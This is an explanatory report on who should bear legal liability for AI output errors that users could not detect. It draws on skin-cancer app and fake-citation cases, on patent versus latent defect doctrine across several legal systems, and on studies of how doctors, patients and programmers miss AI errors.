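# Who should bear liability for AI errors that users could not have detected

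## The problem and the basic legal terms

The law of liability for AI errors determines who bears the loss when someone is harmed because a person relied on an AI system's wrong output. Most of the rules belong to tort law, which the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) describes as the rules for remedying harms caused by a person's wrongful or injurious actions. Judges developed much of tort law case by case, long before people relied on AI systems.

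An output error is a wrong statement, classification, recommendation or action that an AI system produces in a particular use. Here, an output error is undetectable if a reasonable user, using the means available then, would not have found it through time, effort and expense proportionate to the stakes. Lawyers have long drawn a related distinction between patent defects in goods, which an ordinary inspection reveals, and latent defects, which it does not.

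### The mole and the missing case

The first example comes from the European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026). A company distributes an app that takes a photograph of the user's skin and returns automated advice on whether to see a doctor. A woman who has skin cancer uploads a picture, and the app answers that she doesn't need to worry.

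The woman is hypothetical, but real apps make this error. *Imaging in Cutaneous Melanoma*, a 2026 review, cites studies in which smartphone apps classed nearly 30% of melanomas as low risk. Another review, *Advancements in Diagnosis of Neoplastic and Inflammatory Skin Diseases* (2025), describes a study of 1,204 pigmented lesions in which SkinVision, a certified app, had a sensitivity (the share of true cases a test catches) between 41% and 83%.

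A laboratory examination of the tissue would settle the diagnosis, but at home she can check the app's answer only by looking at the mole herself, and the evidence suggests that untrained people recognise melanoma poorly. Climstein, Hudson and colleagues (2024), in *Patients poorly recognize lesions of concern that are malignant melanomas*, asked people at two Australian skin clinics, before the examination, whether any mole worried them. Biopsies later confirmed 83 melanomas. The patients had flagged 18 of them (21.7%), and the ones they missed were about as large as the ones they noticed. An app user differs from these patients because she has already picked out the mole she photographs, and earlier studies cited in the paper put self-detection at 40% to 74%. But being able to pick out a mole does not mean being able to overrule a specific verdict on it. Even general practitioners caught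 only 29% of melanomas in one study the paper cites, compared with 60% for doctors who specialise in skin cancer.

To discover the error, she would have needed a medical appointment and probably a biopsy, but the app exists to tell her whether she needs the appointment. If a mole bleeds or changes shape, there is a good argument for seeing a doctor whatever the app says, since a visit is a small burden compared with an untreated cancer. The argument is much weaker for an ordinary-looking mole, because a user who booked a doctor after every all-clear would have no use for the app.

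In the second example, a legal research tool gives a lawyer a citation to a court decision that does not exist. This happened in *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 insurance dispute in the US District Court for the Central District of California. One of the plaintiff's lawyers used AI tools to prepare an outline, which colleagues at a second firm worked into a ten-page brief. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the research. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cited authorities did not exist. The ABA Journal reported that the lawyer later named the tools as CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini, but it never became clear which of them produced the fake citations.

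The special master, a retired magistrate judge whom the court had appointed to handle a dispute over documents, caught the problem. He wrote that the cited authorities had persuaded "or at least intrigued" him. When he looked them up on the legal database Westlaw to read more, he found that two did not exist. The text gave no sign that the cases were invented, but any lawyer in the case could have discovered it with a single search before filing.

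Other errors of this kind take more work to find. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a criminal appeal in the Sixth Circuit, the lawyer filed briefs he had drafted with CoCounsel. The authorities at issue were all real, but three quotations appeared nowhere in them, and one decision described as reversing a sentence enhancement had upheld it. A lawyer who only confirmed that the authorities existed would have missed these errors. Finding them meant reading the sources, which is ordinary legal work and well within what the definition requires of a lawyer.

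The definition does not require a client to find a false citation in her lawyers' work. Mrs Lacey, the plaintiff, had hired lawyers so that she would not have to research privilege law herself, and the special master wrote that she was "clearly not at fault". Whether an error is detectable therefore depends on who is looking, since the lawyer could easily have found the false citation but Mrs Lacey practically could not.

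### The parties

Four parties can bear the loss. The developer builds the AI system and supplies it to others. The deployer is a business or institution, such as a hospital or an airline, that uses the system to provide its own services. The user receives the output and acts on it; a professional user does so in the course of a skilled occupation. The person harmed may be the user or a third party who never used the system.

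| Example | Developer | Deployer | User | Person harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin-cancer app | App company | None | Consumer | The same consumer |
| Invented citation | Maker of the research tool | Law firm | Lawyer | Client |
| Hospital cancer test | Maker of the AI system | Hospital | Staff who read the result | Patient |

The last row is another of the European Law Institute's illustrations, in which a hospital's AI system wrongly classes a patient's tissue as free of cancer, treatment comes late, and the patient dies. (The Institute calls the hospital the "user", but this report calls it the deployer.) In a further illustration, a self-driving taxi crashes and injures its passenger and a bystander. The passenger chose to get in, but the bystander bought nothing, read no warning and had no output to check, so it hardly makes sense to ask whether she could have detected the error.

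One party can also hold two roles. A hospital that writes its own diagnostic software is both developer and deployer, and a solo lawyer who subscribes to a research tool is both deployer and user.

### Fault, defect and cause

Negligence is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty, breached it, and thereby caused an injury that the law recognises. What counts as reasonable depends on who the defendant is. Doctors, as the Congressional Research Service notes, generally owe patients the care that prevails in their profession, which is a stricter duty than a motorist owes to other people on the road. Filing a brief without looking up its cases could clearly be negligent. It is less clear whether the app company would be negligent, because a company can test its software carefully and still release something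 that misses melanomas.

Under strict liability, an injured person does not have to prove that the seller was careless. The usual American formulation is section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's 1965 statement of the law (reprinted in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*). It makes the seller of a defective and unreasonably dangerous product liable for the physical harm the product causes, even if the seller "has exercised all possible care" and even if the injured person never had a contract with the seller. The woman with the missed melanoma would not need to find out how the company tested its app, but she would still have to show that the app was defective, not just that it was wrong. The European Law Institute warns that harm alone does not prove a defect, and leaves it to national courts to decide whether the public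 may expect a skin-lesion app to be free from the risk of error.

American law sorts product defects into three kinds, following the Restatement (Third) of 1998. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, as when a damaged update leaves one batch of phones running a broken copy of the app. A product has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe, even though every copy works as intended. An app that assesses a blurred photograph when it could have requested a new one might have this kind of defect. A warning defect is a lack of reasonable instructions or warnings, as when the maker doesn't disclose how many melanomas the app misses. Most output errors don't fit the definition of a manufacturing defect well. When an AI system misreads a mole, the cause is usually its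 training, and the next copy would misread the same picture too, so the dispute tends to be about design or warnings. EU law doesn't use these three categories, and its test is whether the product offers the safety that a person is entitled to expect.

To prove causation in American law, a plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened but for the breach or defect, and that the connection is close enough to justify holding the defendant responsible. The app's user would have to show that a correct answer would have sent her to a doctor, and that earlier treatment would have changed the outcome. This is harder when an AI output only prompts a human decision, because the defendant can argue that the decision caused the injury. In the citation case, the special master struck the brief because of the false citations, so that link is direct. But he also observed that the invented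 material was not far off in its account of the substantive law, and nobody can be sure that a brief without false citations would have won the motion.

Under comparative fault, a court divides the loss according to each party's share of the fault. Suppose the app's user watched the mole bleed for months and did nothing. If a court valued her loss at €100,000 and put her share of the fault at 20%, the company would owe €80,000. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive or PLD, also lets a court reduce or refuse compensation where the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. It covers products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. Because users cannot be at fault for missing an undetectable error, the parties in such cases argue about what else the user did or failed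 to do.

Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. The wages that the cancer patient loses during treatment are not pure economic loss, because they follow from a bodily injury. If a client loses a commercial lawsuit because of an invented case, her loss is purely economic. American courts have generally been less willing to hear negligence claims for such losses, and the PLD does not compensate them. The client can still bring a claim against her own lawyer, whose professional duty covers her financial interests, but these limits apply to a claim against the maker of the research tool. The two running examples therefore differ in the type of loss as well as in detectability. Even when no user could have detected an error, the victim may have no product claim if her loss is purely economic.

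### What a liability rule does

A liability rule compensates people for harm and gives others a financial reason to avoid carelessness or defects. The Congressional Research Service adds punishment as a third purpose, which matters mainly where a defendant's conduct was egregious. A single payment often both compensates and deters, because the person who could have acted differently pays the victim. But a payment can also deter without compensating everyone affected. In *Lacey*, the special master ordered the two law firms to pay $31,100 to the opposing party. The order may well make other lawyers more careful, but the client got no money from it and lost her motion.

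It helps to keep three questions about any AI error separate. They are easy to confuse because they have the same answer in many everyday accidents, such as a crash caused by a driver looking at a phone.

One question is who could have prevented the error. The developer of the skin app chooses the training images, the testing conditions and the point at which the app advises a visit to the doctor. *From ABCD to AI*, a 2026 comparison of AI models for melanoma screening, reports that apps with a claimed sensitivity of 95% in retrospective trials often fall short of 80% when lay people use them, and points to poor lighting and differences between phone cameras. Making an app more cautious also has drawbacks. In the SkinVision study, the app labelled 27 times as many lesions high risk as dermatologists did. A company that set its app to flag still more would miss fewer cancers but send more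 healthy people for unnecessary excisions, and no reasonable effort would prevent every error.

A separate question is who could have found the error once the system had made it. The European Law Institute asks a similar question when it tries to distinguish software products from services, namely who primarily oversees and assesses the output. A driver who follows a navigation tool is the first to judge whether the route makes sense. A traveller who asks at a railway service desk relies on the employee to check the answer. In the case of the invented citation, the lawyer has the same role as the railway employee. The skin app has no one in that role, so only the user sees its output, and the user is the person least able to judge it.

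The remaining question is who can pay. Courts have justified strict product liability partly by reasoning that a business can often bear or insure against a loss more easily than the consumer it injured. A large app company can spread the cost of missed melanomas over all its subscribers. A start-up with two employees and no insurance may owe the same sum and be unable to pay it, even if it was clearly the party that could have prevented the error. The PLD allows member states to compensate victims through national schemes when the liable company is insolvent or has ceased to exist.

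## How the law divides visible from hidden defects

When a roof rots, a sink falls off a wall or a machine crushes its operator's hand, courts have long decided who pays largely by asking whether somebody could have found the fault by looking. The person who received the thing usually bears the loss from a patent (visible) defect, while the seller or maker usually bears the loss from a latent (hidden) one. But the rules for sales, construction and product injuries differ on who has to inspect and how thoroughly, and New York's highest court eventually abandoned the idea that users alone are responsible for obvious dangers.

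### Sales

Article 1641 of the French Civil Code makes a seller liable for hidden defects that leave the thing unfit for its intended use, or that impair its use so much that the buyer would have refused it or paid less. Under Article 1642, the seller is not liable for apparent defects that the buyer could have discovered. Article 1643 makes the seller liable for hidden defects even if he didn't know of them, unless the contract excludes the guarantee.

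The Cour de cassation (2006), France's highest civil court, ruled that the Code does not require buyers to call in an expert to look for defects. Two people had bought an old house in September 1999, and an expert later found that insects had infested the roof timbers before the sale and that most of the tiles could not withstand frost. Seeing the damage would have meant entering the loft and climbing onto the roof. The court of appeal in Dijon thought the buyers should have done so or hired a professional to do it. They had visited five times and held the keys for two weeks before the sale, ivy hid part of the roof, and water was leaking indoors. The Cour de cassation quashed that decision, also finding that difficult but not impossible access did not show that the buyers could have discovered the defects themselves.

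In an earlier case before the Cour de cassation (1995), the buyer of a used car noticed that it handled oddly and asked for a court-ordered examination, which found crash damage and repairs so poor that the car was dangerous to drive. The appeal judges had called these defects apparent. The Cour de cassation disagreed, because only the expert's examination had established that they existed and how serious they were. French courts expect more of professional buyers, according to INC, the national consumer institute.

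Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that U.S. states have adopted, sales carry implied warranties by default, which are promises of quality that the law adds. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 2-316*, a buyer who examined the goods as fully as she wanted before the contract, or refused to examine them, gets no implied warranty for defects that an examination ought to have revealed to her. The official comments in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text* explain that a refusal counts only if the seller demanded a full examination, and that merely making the goods available isn't enough. Which defects the buyer should have found depends on her skill and the normal way of examining such goods, so a professional buying in her own field bears the risk of defects that a professional ought to notice, even if a layperson would miss them. If the circumstances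 did not permit chemical testing, the buyer keeps her warranty against defects that only such testing would reveal.

Section 2-608 of the Code lets a buyer revoke her acceptance of goods if a defect substantially reduces their value to her and she missed it because it was hard to discover or because she relied on the seller's assurances. She must revoke within a reasonable time after she finds the defect or should have found it.

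The UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG), which mostly governs sales between businesses in different countries, requires more of buyers. Article 35(3) releases the seller from the convention's default quality standards for any fault that the buyer knew of, or could not have been unaware of, when they made the contract. After delivery, the buyer must examine the goods, or have someone else do so, "within as short a period as is practicable" (Article 38, quoted in the UN trade law commission's case digest, UNCITRAL, 2016). Under Article 39, the buyer must notify the seller within a reasonable time after she discovered the fault or ought to have discovered it, or lose the right to rely on it. Even for a hidden fault, the limit is two years from delivery, unless a contractual guarantee sets a different period. Under Article 40, the seller cannot rely on late inspection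 or notice if he knew of the fault, or could not have been unaware of it, and did not tell the buyer.

### Buildings

A defective building often injures someone who never had a chance to inspect it. In *Slavin v. Kay* (1958), a Florida case, a sink fell from the wall of a motel bathroom and hurt a guest, who sued both the motel and the plumbing contractor. The trial judge directed a verdict for both defendants. As the Florida District Courts of Appeal (1997) recount, the state's supreme court reversed the verdict for the contractor and held that contractors remain liable for injuries from a latent defect after the owner has accepted the building.

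If a defect is patent, meaning that a reasonably careful inspection would reveal it, liability passes from the contractor to the owner when the owner accepts the work. The reasoning, quoted by the Florida District Court of Appeals in *Winn-Dixie Stores, Inc. v. Fellows* (1963), is that an owner who takes possession deprives the contractor of the chance to put the work right. Courts presume that the owner first inspected the work with reasonable care, whether or not he did, and that by taking it anyway he "accepts the defects and the negligence that caused them as his own". In *El Shorafa v. Ruprecht* (1977), a Florida appeal court treated an owner who learned of a hidden defect and did nothing about it like one who had accepted a visible defect.

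The rule can be hard on victims. In *Easterday v. Masiello* (Supreme Court of Florida, 1988), a mother sued the architect and engineer of a county jail after her son died by suicide in a cell whose air-conditioning duct had no protective grille. She conceded that the defect was patent, but asked the court to abandon *Slavin* because tort law had changed so much since the 1950s. The court refused because it thought it unfair to keep holding a contractor responsible for visible defects after the owner had accepted the building and taken over its maintenance. It noted that victims could still sue the owner. It also relied on an earlier road case in which the state transport department had inspected the work and knew as much about road construction as the contractor did.

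### Machines

New York once made the same distinction for machines. In *Campo v. Scofield* (1950), a man was feeding onions into a topping machine on his son's farm when its steel rollers caught his hands, and he lost both. The machine had no guard, and stopping it meant shifting a gear on the tractor, about fifteen feet away. The New York Court of Appeals dismissed his claim, holding that a manufacturer must keep a machine free of latent defects and concealed dangers but has no duty to protect users from a danger that everyone can see. The court reasoned that the maker of a sound axe is likewise not liable for cuts. The judges acknowledged the argument for requiring guards but left the decision to the legislature.

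The rule lasted until the New York Court of Appeals' *Micallef v. Miehle Co* (1976). Paul Micallef, a printing press operator, was holding a strip of plastic against a spinning printing plate to remove a speck when the press pulled in his hand. He knew about the danger, but stopping the press would have interrupted printing for at least three hours. Operators throughout the industry cleaned plates this way, and the manufacturer's representatives had watched his colleagues do it. An engineer testified that at least three types of guard would have protected him without getting in the way of the cleaning, and that two had been available for more than thirty years.

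The court gave several reasons for dropping the *Campo* rule. The rule protected a manufacturer whenever the danger was easy to see, even if the injured person had not seen it. It also gave manufacturers no reason to fix blatant dangers, and the judges quoted a Washington court's view that the law should "discourage misdesign rather than encouraging it in its obvious form". Guards exist to protect people when they are careless, so a victim's carelessness would be an odd reason to excuse a manufacturer for leaving one off. Technology had also become harder to understand. The court quoted one of its own recent decisions, which said that many products "defy detection of defect", except perhaps by an expert who takes them apart.

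Since then, New York manufacturers have had to take reasonable care in their designs, weighing the likelihood and gravity of harm against the burden of taking precautions. Whether a danger was obvious still matters when a jury decides if the user was careful enough. Micallef won a new trial rather than damages, and the court noted that nobody had yet presented evidence of what a guard would cost compared with the whole machine.

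### Finding a danger and removing it

| Setting | Who must look | How hard | Who bears a visible defect | Who bears a hidden defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French sales | Buyer | As far as she can unaided, without hiring an expert | Buyer | Seller, unless the contract validly excludes it |
| US sales | Buyer who examines the goods, or refuses a demand to | As people with her skill normally would | Buyer | Seller, unless it disclaims the warranty |
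| International sales | Buyer | As soon as practicable | Buyer | Seller, if the buyer gives notice in time |
| Florida construction | Owner | With reasonable care | Owner | Contractor |
| New York machines, *Campo* | User | As a casual observer would | User | Careless manufacturer |
| New York machines, *Micallef* | User | With reasonable care | Careless manufacturer, with the user's own carelessness counting against her | Careless manufacturer |

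In every row but the last, who bears the loss depends on who could have found the defect. This makes sense when finding a defect lets someone avoid the loss. A buyer who sees rot in the timbers can walk away or offer less, and a motel owner who sees a loose sink can have it fixed before a guest arrives. The same reasoning explains why the law demands more of professionals, who can find more defects with the same effort.

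Micallef's accident shows where the logic fails. He could see the rollers, but he could not redesign the press, and his job required him to put his hand near them. The manufacturer could have fitted a guard once and protected every operator. The New York Court of Appeals wrote that responsibility belongs with "the one in the best position to have eliminated those dangers", who may not be the person able to see them.

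A developer can be partly at fault even for an AI error that the user could easily have found. A lawyer can catch an invented citation with one search, but the developer of the research tool could program it to look up every citation before displaying it. If that check is cheap and reliable, there is a good case for holding the developer partly responsible, even though the lawyer was careless. Whether the user could have found an error is a good guide to the user's fault, but a court that asks only that would never consider the tool's design and so could misjudge the developer's fault.

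### Known error rates and unknown errors

People know that AI systems make mistakes, but they don't know which answers to avoid. The danger from the onion machine's rollers was open in a fuller sense, because the farmer could see where it was and so knew where not to put his hands.

Suppose a research tool gets 50 of every 1,000 answers wrong, and the wrong ones look just like the right ones. A user who knows this rate can tell only that each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong. To catch all 50 errors, she would have to check all 1,000 answers.

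Now suppose that 40 of the 50 wrong answers contradict themselves, and so do 95 of the 950 right ones. Of the 135 answers with a contradiction, 40 are wrong, or about 30%. Of the other 865, 10 are wrong, or just over 1%. The overall error rate is still 5%, but the user now has a reason to distrust the self-contradictory answers more than the rest. An error is patent only if the particular output contains a sign of this kind, and the sign is clear enough that a reasonable person would notice it and understand what it meant.

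A user can see an output in full and still miss the error, as when the woman with skin cancer reads every word of the app's all-clear but can't tell that it is false. New York's rule on strict liability drew a similar distinction. Under the passage that the New York Court of Appeals quoted in Micallef's case, a user's failure to notice a defect counted against him only if reasonable care would have led him both to discover the defect and to perceive its danger. Florida's courts likewise ask whether a careful owner would have recognised that a condition was dangerous, not just whether it was in plain view.

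A user may be able to find an error by checking, even when nothing in the output hints at it. Whether she can depends partly on her skill, as it does for a buyer of goods. It also depends on time. A lawyer drafting a brief can read the cases, but one who gets an answer from a tool in the middle of a hearing may have to respond to the judge within seconds. Cost matters too, which is why the French court would not require ordinary house buyers to hire an expert. The user also needs access to a source independent of the AI system, such as a legal database that can show that a case does not exist. If she asks the same tool whether its answer was right, it may repeat the mistake, because both answers come from the same model.

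### A test in steps

A court could combine these considerations as follows.

1. Identify who received the output, what skills a person in that position normally has, and how much time she had before she needed to act.
2. Ask whether anything in the output or the surrounding facts would have shown such a person that the output was wrong. If so, the error was patent.
3. If not, look for an independent source or method that she could have used in the time available. If there was none, the error was undetectable.
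4. Ask whether that check would probably have exposed this particular error.
5. Compare the cost of checking with the stakes, as they looked before anyone knew that this output was wrong.

An error is also undetectable if it fails at the fourth or fifth step. If it passes both, it is detectable even though the output showed no sign of it, and a user who did not check was probably careless.

The fifth step is the easiest to get wrong. A fair comparison includes the effort of checking every similar answer the user received, because before the harm she had no reason to single out the bad one. The mistake is to count only the one check that would have prevented the harm, which in hindsight always seems like little effort by comparison.

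In *Lacey*, the user was a trained lawyer preparing a brief. Nothing in the text showed that the cases were invented, so the errors were not patent. But a database search would have exposed them, and checking all 27 citations would have been modest work for a filing that could decide a motion, so the errors were detectable.

The fourth step matters more in the *Farris* appeal, where searching for the case names would not have exposed the false quotations. The lawyer had to read the cases to find them. Lawyers are trained to do that, and a criminal appeal certainly justifies the time. The answer might change if a tool misread a foreign statute that exists only in a language the lawyer doesn't know, because she would need a translator or a foreign colleague to find the mistake.

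The test gives a different result for Mrs Lacey, the client, even though the false citations are the same. She may have been able to look up a case name online, but she had no training in judging a brief, and to check it properly she would have had to pay a second set of lawyers to repeat the work of the first. The Cour de cassation refused to demand something similar of the house buyers.

The skin-cancer app is a harder case. The user is a layperson at home who probably has days or weeks to act, but if the mole looks ordinary, nothing about it contradicts the all-clear. She can see a doctor, but a general practitioner might not catch the error, since those in the study mentioned earlier caught few melanomas. Certainty would require a biopsy, which is close to the destructive disassembly that the New York judges had in mind when they wrote about products that only an expert can examine. The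 stakes are high and a single visit is a small burden, but a visit after every all-clear would defeat the purpose of the app, so the error counts as undetectable when the mole looks ordinary.

If the mole is bleeding, the answer is less certain. French sales law suggests that a symptom does not make the underlying fault apparent, since the buyer of the damaged car had noticed its strange handling and still won. But he had asked an expert about the symptom, as a careful person would. A user who watches a mole bleed for months has a specific reason to doubt the app and an easy way to act on it. The fifth step now counts against her, because she would only have to check one suspicious result, not every result. A court could reasonably reduce her compensation even if it held the company liable.

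### Objections to the comparison

These rules fit AI imperfectly. A buyer inspects a house once and then accepts it, but an AI system generates a new output each time someone uses it, and nobody "accepts" an output in the legal sense. The examination in section 2-316 takes place before the contract, when the outputs that will later cause harm do not exist yet. The Florida rule rests partly on the fact that an owner who takes over a building shuts the contractor out, but many AI developers keep running their systems on their own servers and can correct them at any time. A hospital that signs off on an AI system after a trial period should not automatically take over responsibility for visible defects the way a building owner does.

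But in injury cases, the distinction between visible and hidden dangers does not depend on acceptance. Neither the man with the onion machine nor Micallef had bought the machine that injured him, and in both cases the judges considered what a person could see while using it. Even in sales law, a buyer who unreasonably fails to examine goods before using them may be the cause of her own injury, according to the Hawaii State Legislature's comments. The same reasoning can apply to a user who reads an output and then acts on it.

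Some users also do something very much like acceptance. A lawyer who signs and files a brief presents its contents to the court as her own work. The old Florida formula about builders' mistakes, that the owner "stands forth as their author", describes her position rather well. The app's user only follows the advice and makes no such statement to anyone.

Another objection is that, even on this comparison, every error is patent if everyone knows that a tool is wrong 5% of the time, because the user knew what she was getting. The Dijon judges reasoned partly in this way about the old house. They thought its age made the buyers' failure to inspect the roof more negligent, presumably because old roofs are often bad. Their decision was still overturned. The buyers may well have known that old houses tend to have rotten timbers, but they could not see the rot in this one.

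The objection would also bring back the worst feature of *Campo*. If a published error rate made every error patent, a developer could protect itself by announcing that its tool was unreliable, and the least reliable tools would get the most protection. (Whether a warning should have that effect is a separate question, which depends on what the warning enables the user to do.) An overall rate can also hide what the developer knows. Suppose a company's tests show that its app misses one type of melanoma far more often than others, and it publishes only the average. Under Article 40 of the CISG, a seller of goods cannot rely on the buyer's failure to inspect if the seller knew of a fault and did not disclose it, and it is hard to see why the app company should be treated more favorably.

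Knowledge of past errors matters, especially when they come from the same source. In a case before the Florida District Courts of Appeal (2007), a contractor argued that three earlier incidents on a set of monkey bars had put the owner on notice, so the owner should be liable for the next injury even if the defect was latent. The trial judge ruled for the contractor, but the appeal court reversed because the parties still disputed the facts, including whether there was a defect at all. The argument is stronger there than it is for AI, since all the incidents involved the same bars and the owner could have closed them. But a lawyer who has already received three invented cases from a research tool has much less excuse for trusting the fourth. A known error rate means more checking is reasonable at the fifth step, and at a high enough rate a careful person would check everything or stop using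 the tool. Someone who does neither is careless, even though the individual errors are still hidden.

Businesses that know the failure rate in advance can also agree on who pays. UNCITRAL describes a contract for television sets in which the seller promised to reimburse the buyer's servicing costs to the extent that more than 5% of the sets were defective. The buyer failed to examine the sets and give notice as the CISG requires, and the seller tried to avoid paying on that ground, but the court held it to its promise. Both sides had known that some sets would fail and had used the rate to divide the cost, without expecting the buyer to find the defective ones first.

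## What users can and cannot detect

Whether a reasonable user would have found an error is partly a question of fact. Researchers have begun to answer it by planting mistakes in AI outputs and counting how many people catch them. These results can't settle what the law should expect, because a whole profession can be careless. But if most trained doctors or programmers miss a certain kind of error, a court that blames one person for missing it is requiring unusual skill.

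### Doubting, checking and relying

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people respond to wrong answers from AI systems such as an airline's chatbot. It distinguishes scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). Any of these can occur without the others. In a 2025 survey of software developers, cited in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025), 84% used AI tools or planned to, although more distrusted the output (46%) than trusted it (33%).

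All 18 studies in the review's overview examined reliance, but only six examined verification and only two examined scepticism. This makes it hard to tell why people miss errors. A user catches an error only if she checks the output and the check finds the error. The probability that a check finds the error is the detection rate, m. If half of all users check and m is 60%, users catch 30% of the errors. Most experiments report only this combined figure.

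*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory that a language model can write correct text for a while and then switch to invented text at a point that one could calculate in advance. If so, even a user who checks may miss the errors. A lawyer who spot-checks the first paragraphs of a brief, for example, would see only correct text and trust the rest.

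Language models write in small units called tokens, and a mechanism called attention determines how much each earlier token counts towards the choice of the next one. The researchers reduce this to a single attention unit and four kinds of content: neutral facts, correct law, an unsettled legal question in the prompt, and false law. Each kind is represented by a vector, a short list of numbers. At every step the model takes a weighted average of the vectors so far and produces the kind of content that overlaps with it most. Their example is based on a 2023 case in which lawyers filed six invented decisions. The model repeats the facts twice, produces six tokens of correct law and then switches to false law, which at that point has an overlap of 0.477, compared with 0.472 for the next-highest kind.

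If k neutral tokens come first and the unsettled question has no effect on the comparison, the number of correct tokens before the switch is the following, rounded up:

n = [k · e^(A·B/T) · A·(B − D)] / [e^(B·B/T) · B·(D − B)]

A dot between two letters means the overlap of their vectors, and T sets how strongly attention favours similar tokens. In the example, the switch happens because false law overlaps with correct law more (0.72) than correct law overlaps with itself (0.64). With those numbers, correct text always switches to false text if it runs long enough.

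But the researchers chose the numbers themselves instead of measuring the vectors in a real system, and they describe the model as an intentional simplification. The example therefore shows that such a switch is possible, not that commercial tools have one. The arithmetic also doesn't support their claim that the unsettled question triggers the invention. Removing the question's two tokens from the last step of the example makes the switch come sooner, after four correct tokens instead of six. Their advice to check every citation, not just a sample, is sound whether or not the theory is right.

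### Doctors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

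The group given flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the group given error-free advice. Their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5%. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap in correct leading diagnoses on the altered ones was about 29 percentage points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included a no-AI baseline. Wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below that baseline.

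*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists read 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

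Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, got a milder result. They gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI answer with its sources and could revise their own. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with physicians correcting 110 wrong answers and abandoning 23 right ones. In the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 31 times (65%). This set-up probably overstates how well doctors resist AI errors, because the physicians had already committed to an answer, whereas a doctor who sees the AI's answer first has none of her own to compare it with.

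Some trials suggest that the danger is small in practice, but they don't show what doctors do when the AI is wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists lost accuracy after AI help in only 0.6% of observations. The comparable figure for the dermatology physicians is 3.1% (23 of 736 decisions). Both are percentages of all decisions, including the many in which the AI was right, so a low figure may mean either that doctors resist bad advice or that they seldom receive any. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial in ordinary clinical work, a classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessment from the notes of those who didn't. The physicians evidently weren't copying the assessment wholesale.

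### Patients and other lay users

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves as the patient in a written scenario, name the conditions they might have, and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the others used whatever they would normally use, mostly an internet search. When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using those models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, a lower rate than people without them.

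Users contributed to the problem by leaving out symptoms, but they also did little to filter the models' suggestions. Of the conditions the models suggested in conversation, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of those in users' final answers. Two users described very similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room and had no way of knowing that someone else had received the opposite answer.

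In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 300 people evaluated medical answers without expert help. On average, they rated AI answers that physicians had judged inaccurate about as valid and trustworthy as answers from doctors. The AI used is now old, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't make the remaining mistakes any easier for a layperson to recognise.

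Detection is hardest when an answer would be fine for most people. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected 15,555 health conversations from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and had another AI model rate them for safety. It rated about one in five as high-risk, with unsafe medication or dosage guidance among the recurring problems. When the rating model also saw what each user had disclosed in earlier conversations, about one in four of the conversations it had called safe turned out to be unsafe for that person. Fasting, for example, carries little risk for a healthy adult but can be dangerous for someone with an ulcer. The user knows about her ulcer but may not know that it matters, and the system often already had the information. (An AI rating is not a clinician's judgment, and the researchers measured risk, not actual harm.)

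### Programmers

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an AI agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in a third of the tasks. In another third it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in the rest it had a silent defect that the checks missed. The instructions stated that the checks covered only basic functionality.

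Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. Their success varied with the defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the average detection rate is a poor guide to any particular error. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 27.8% to 51.4%, although their confidence hardly changed.

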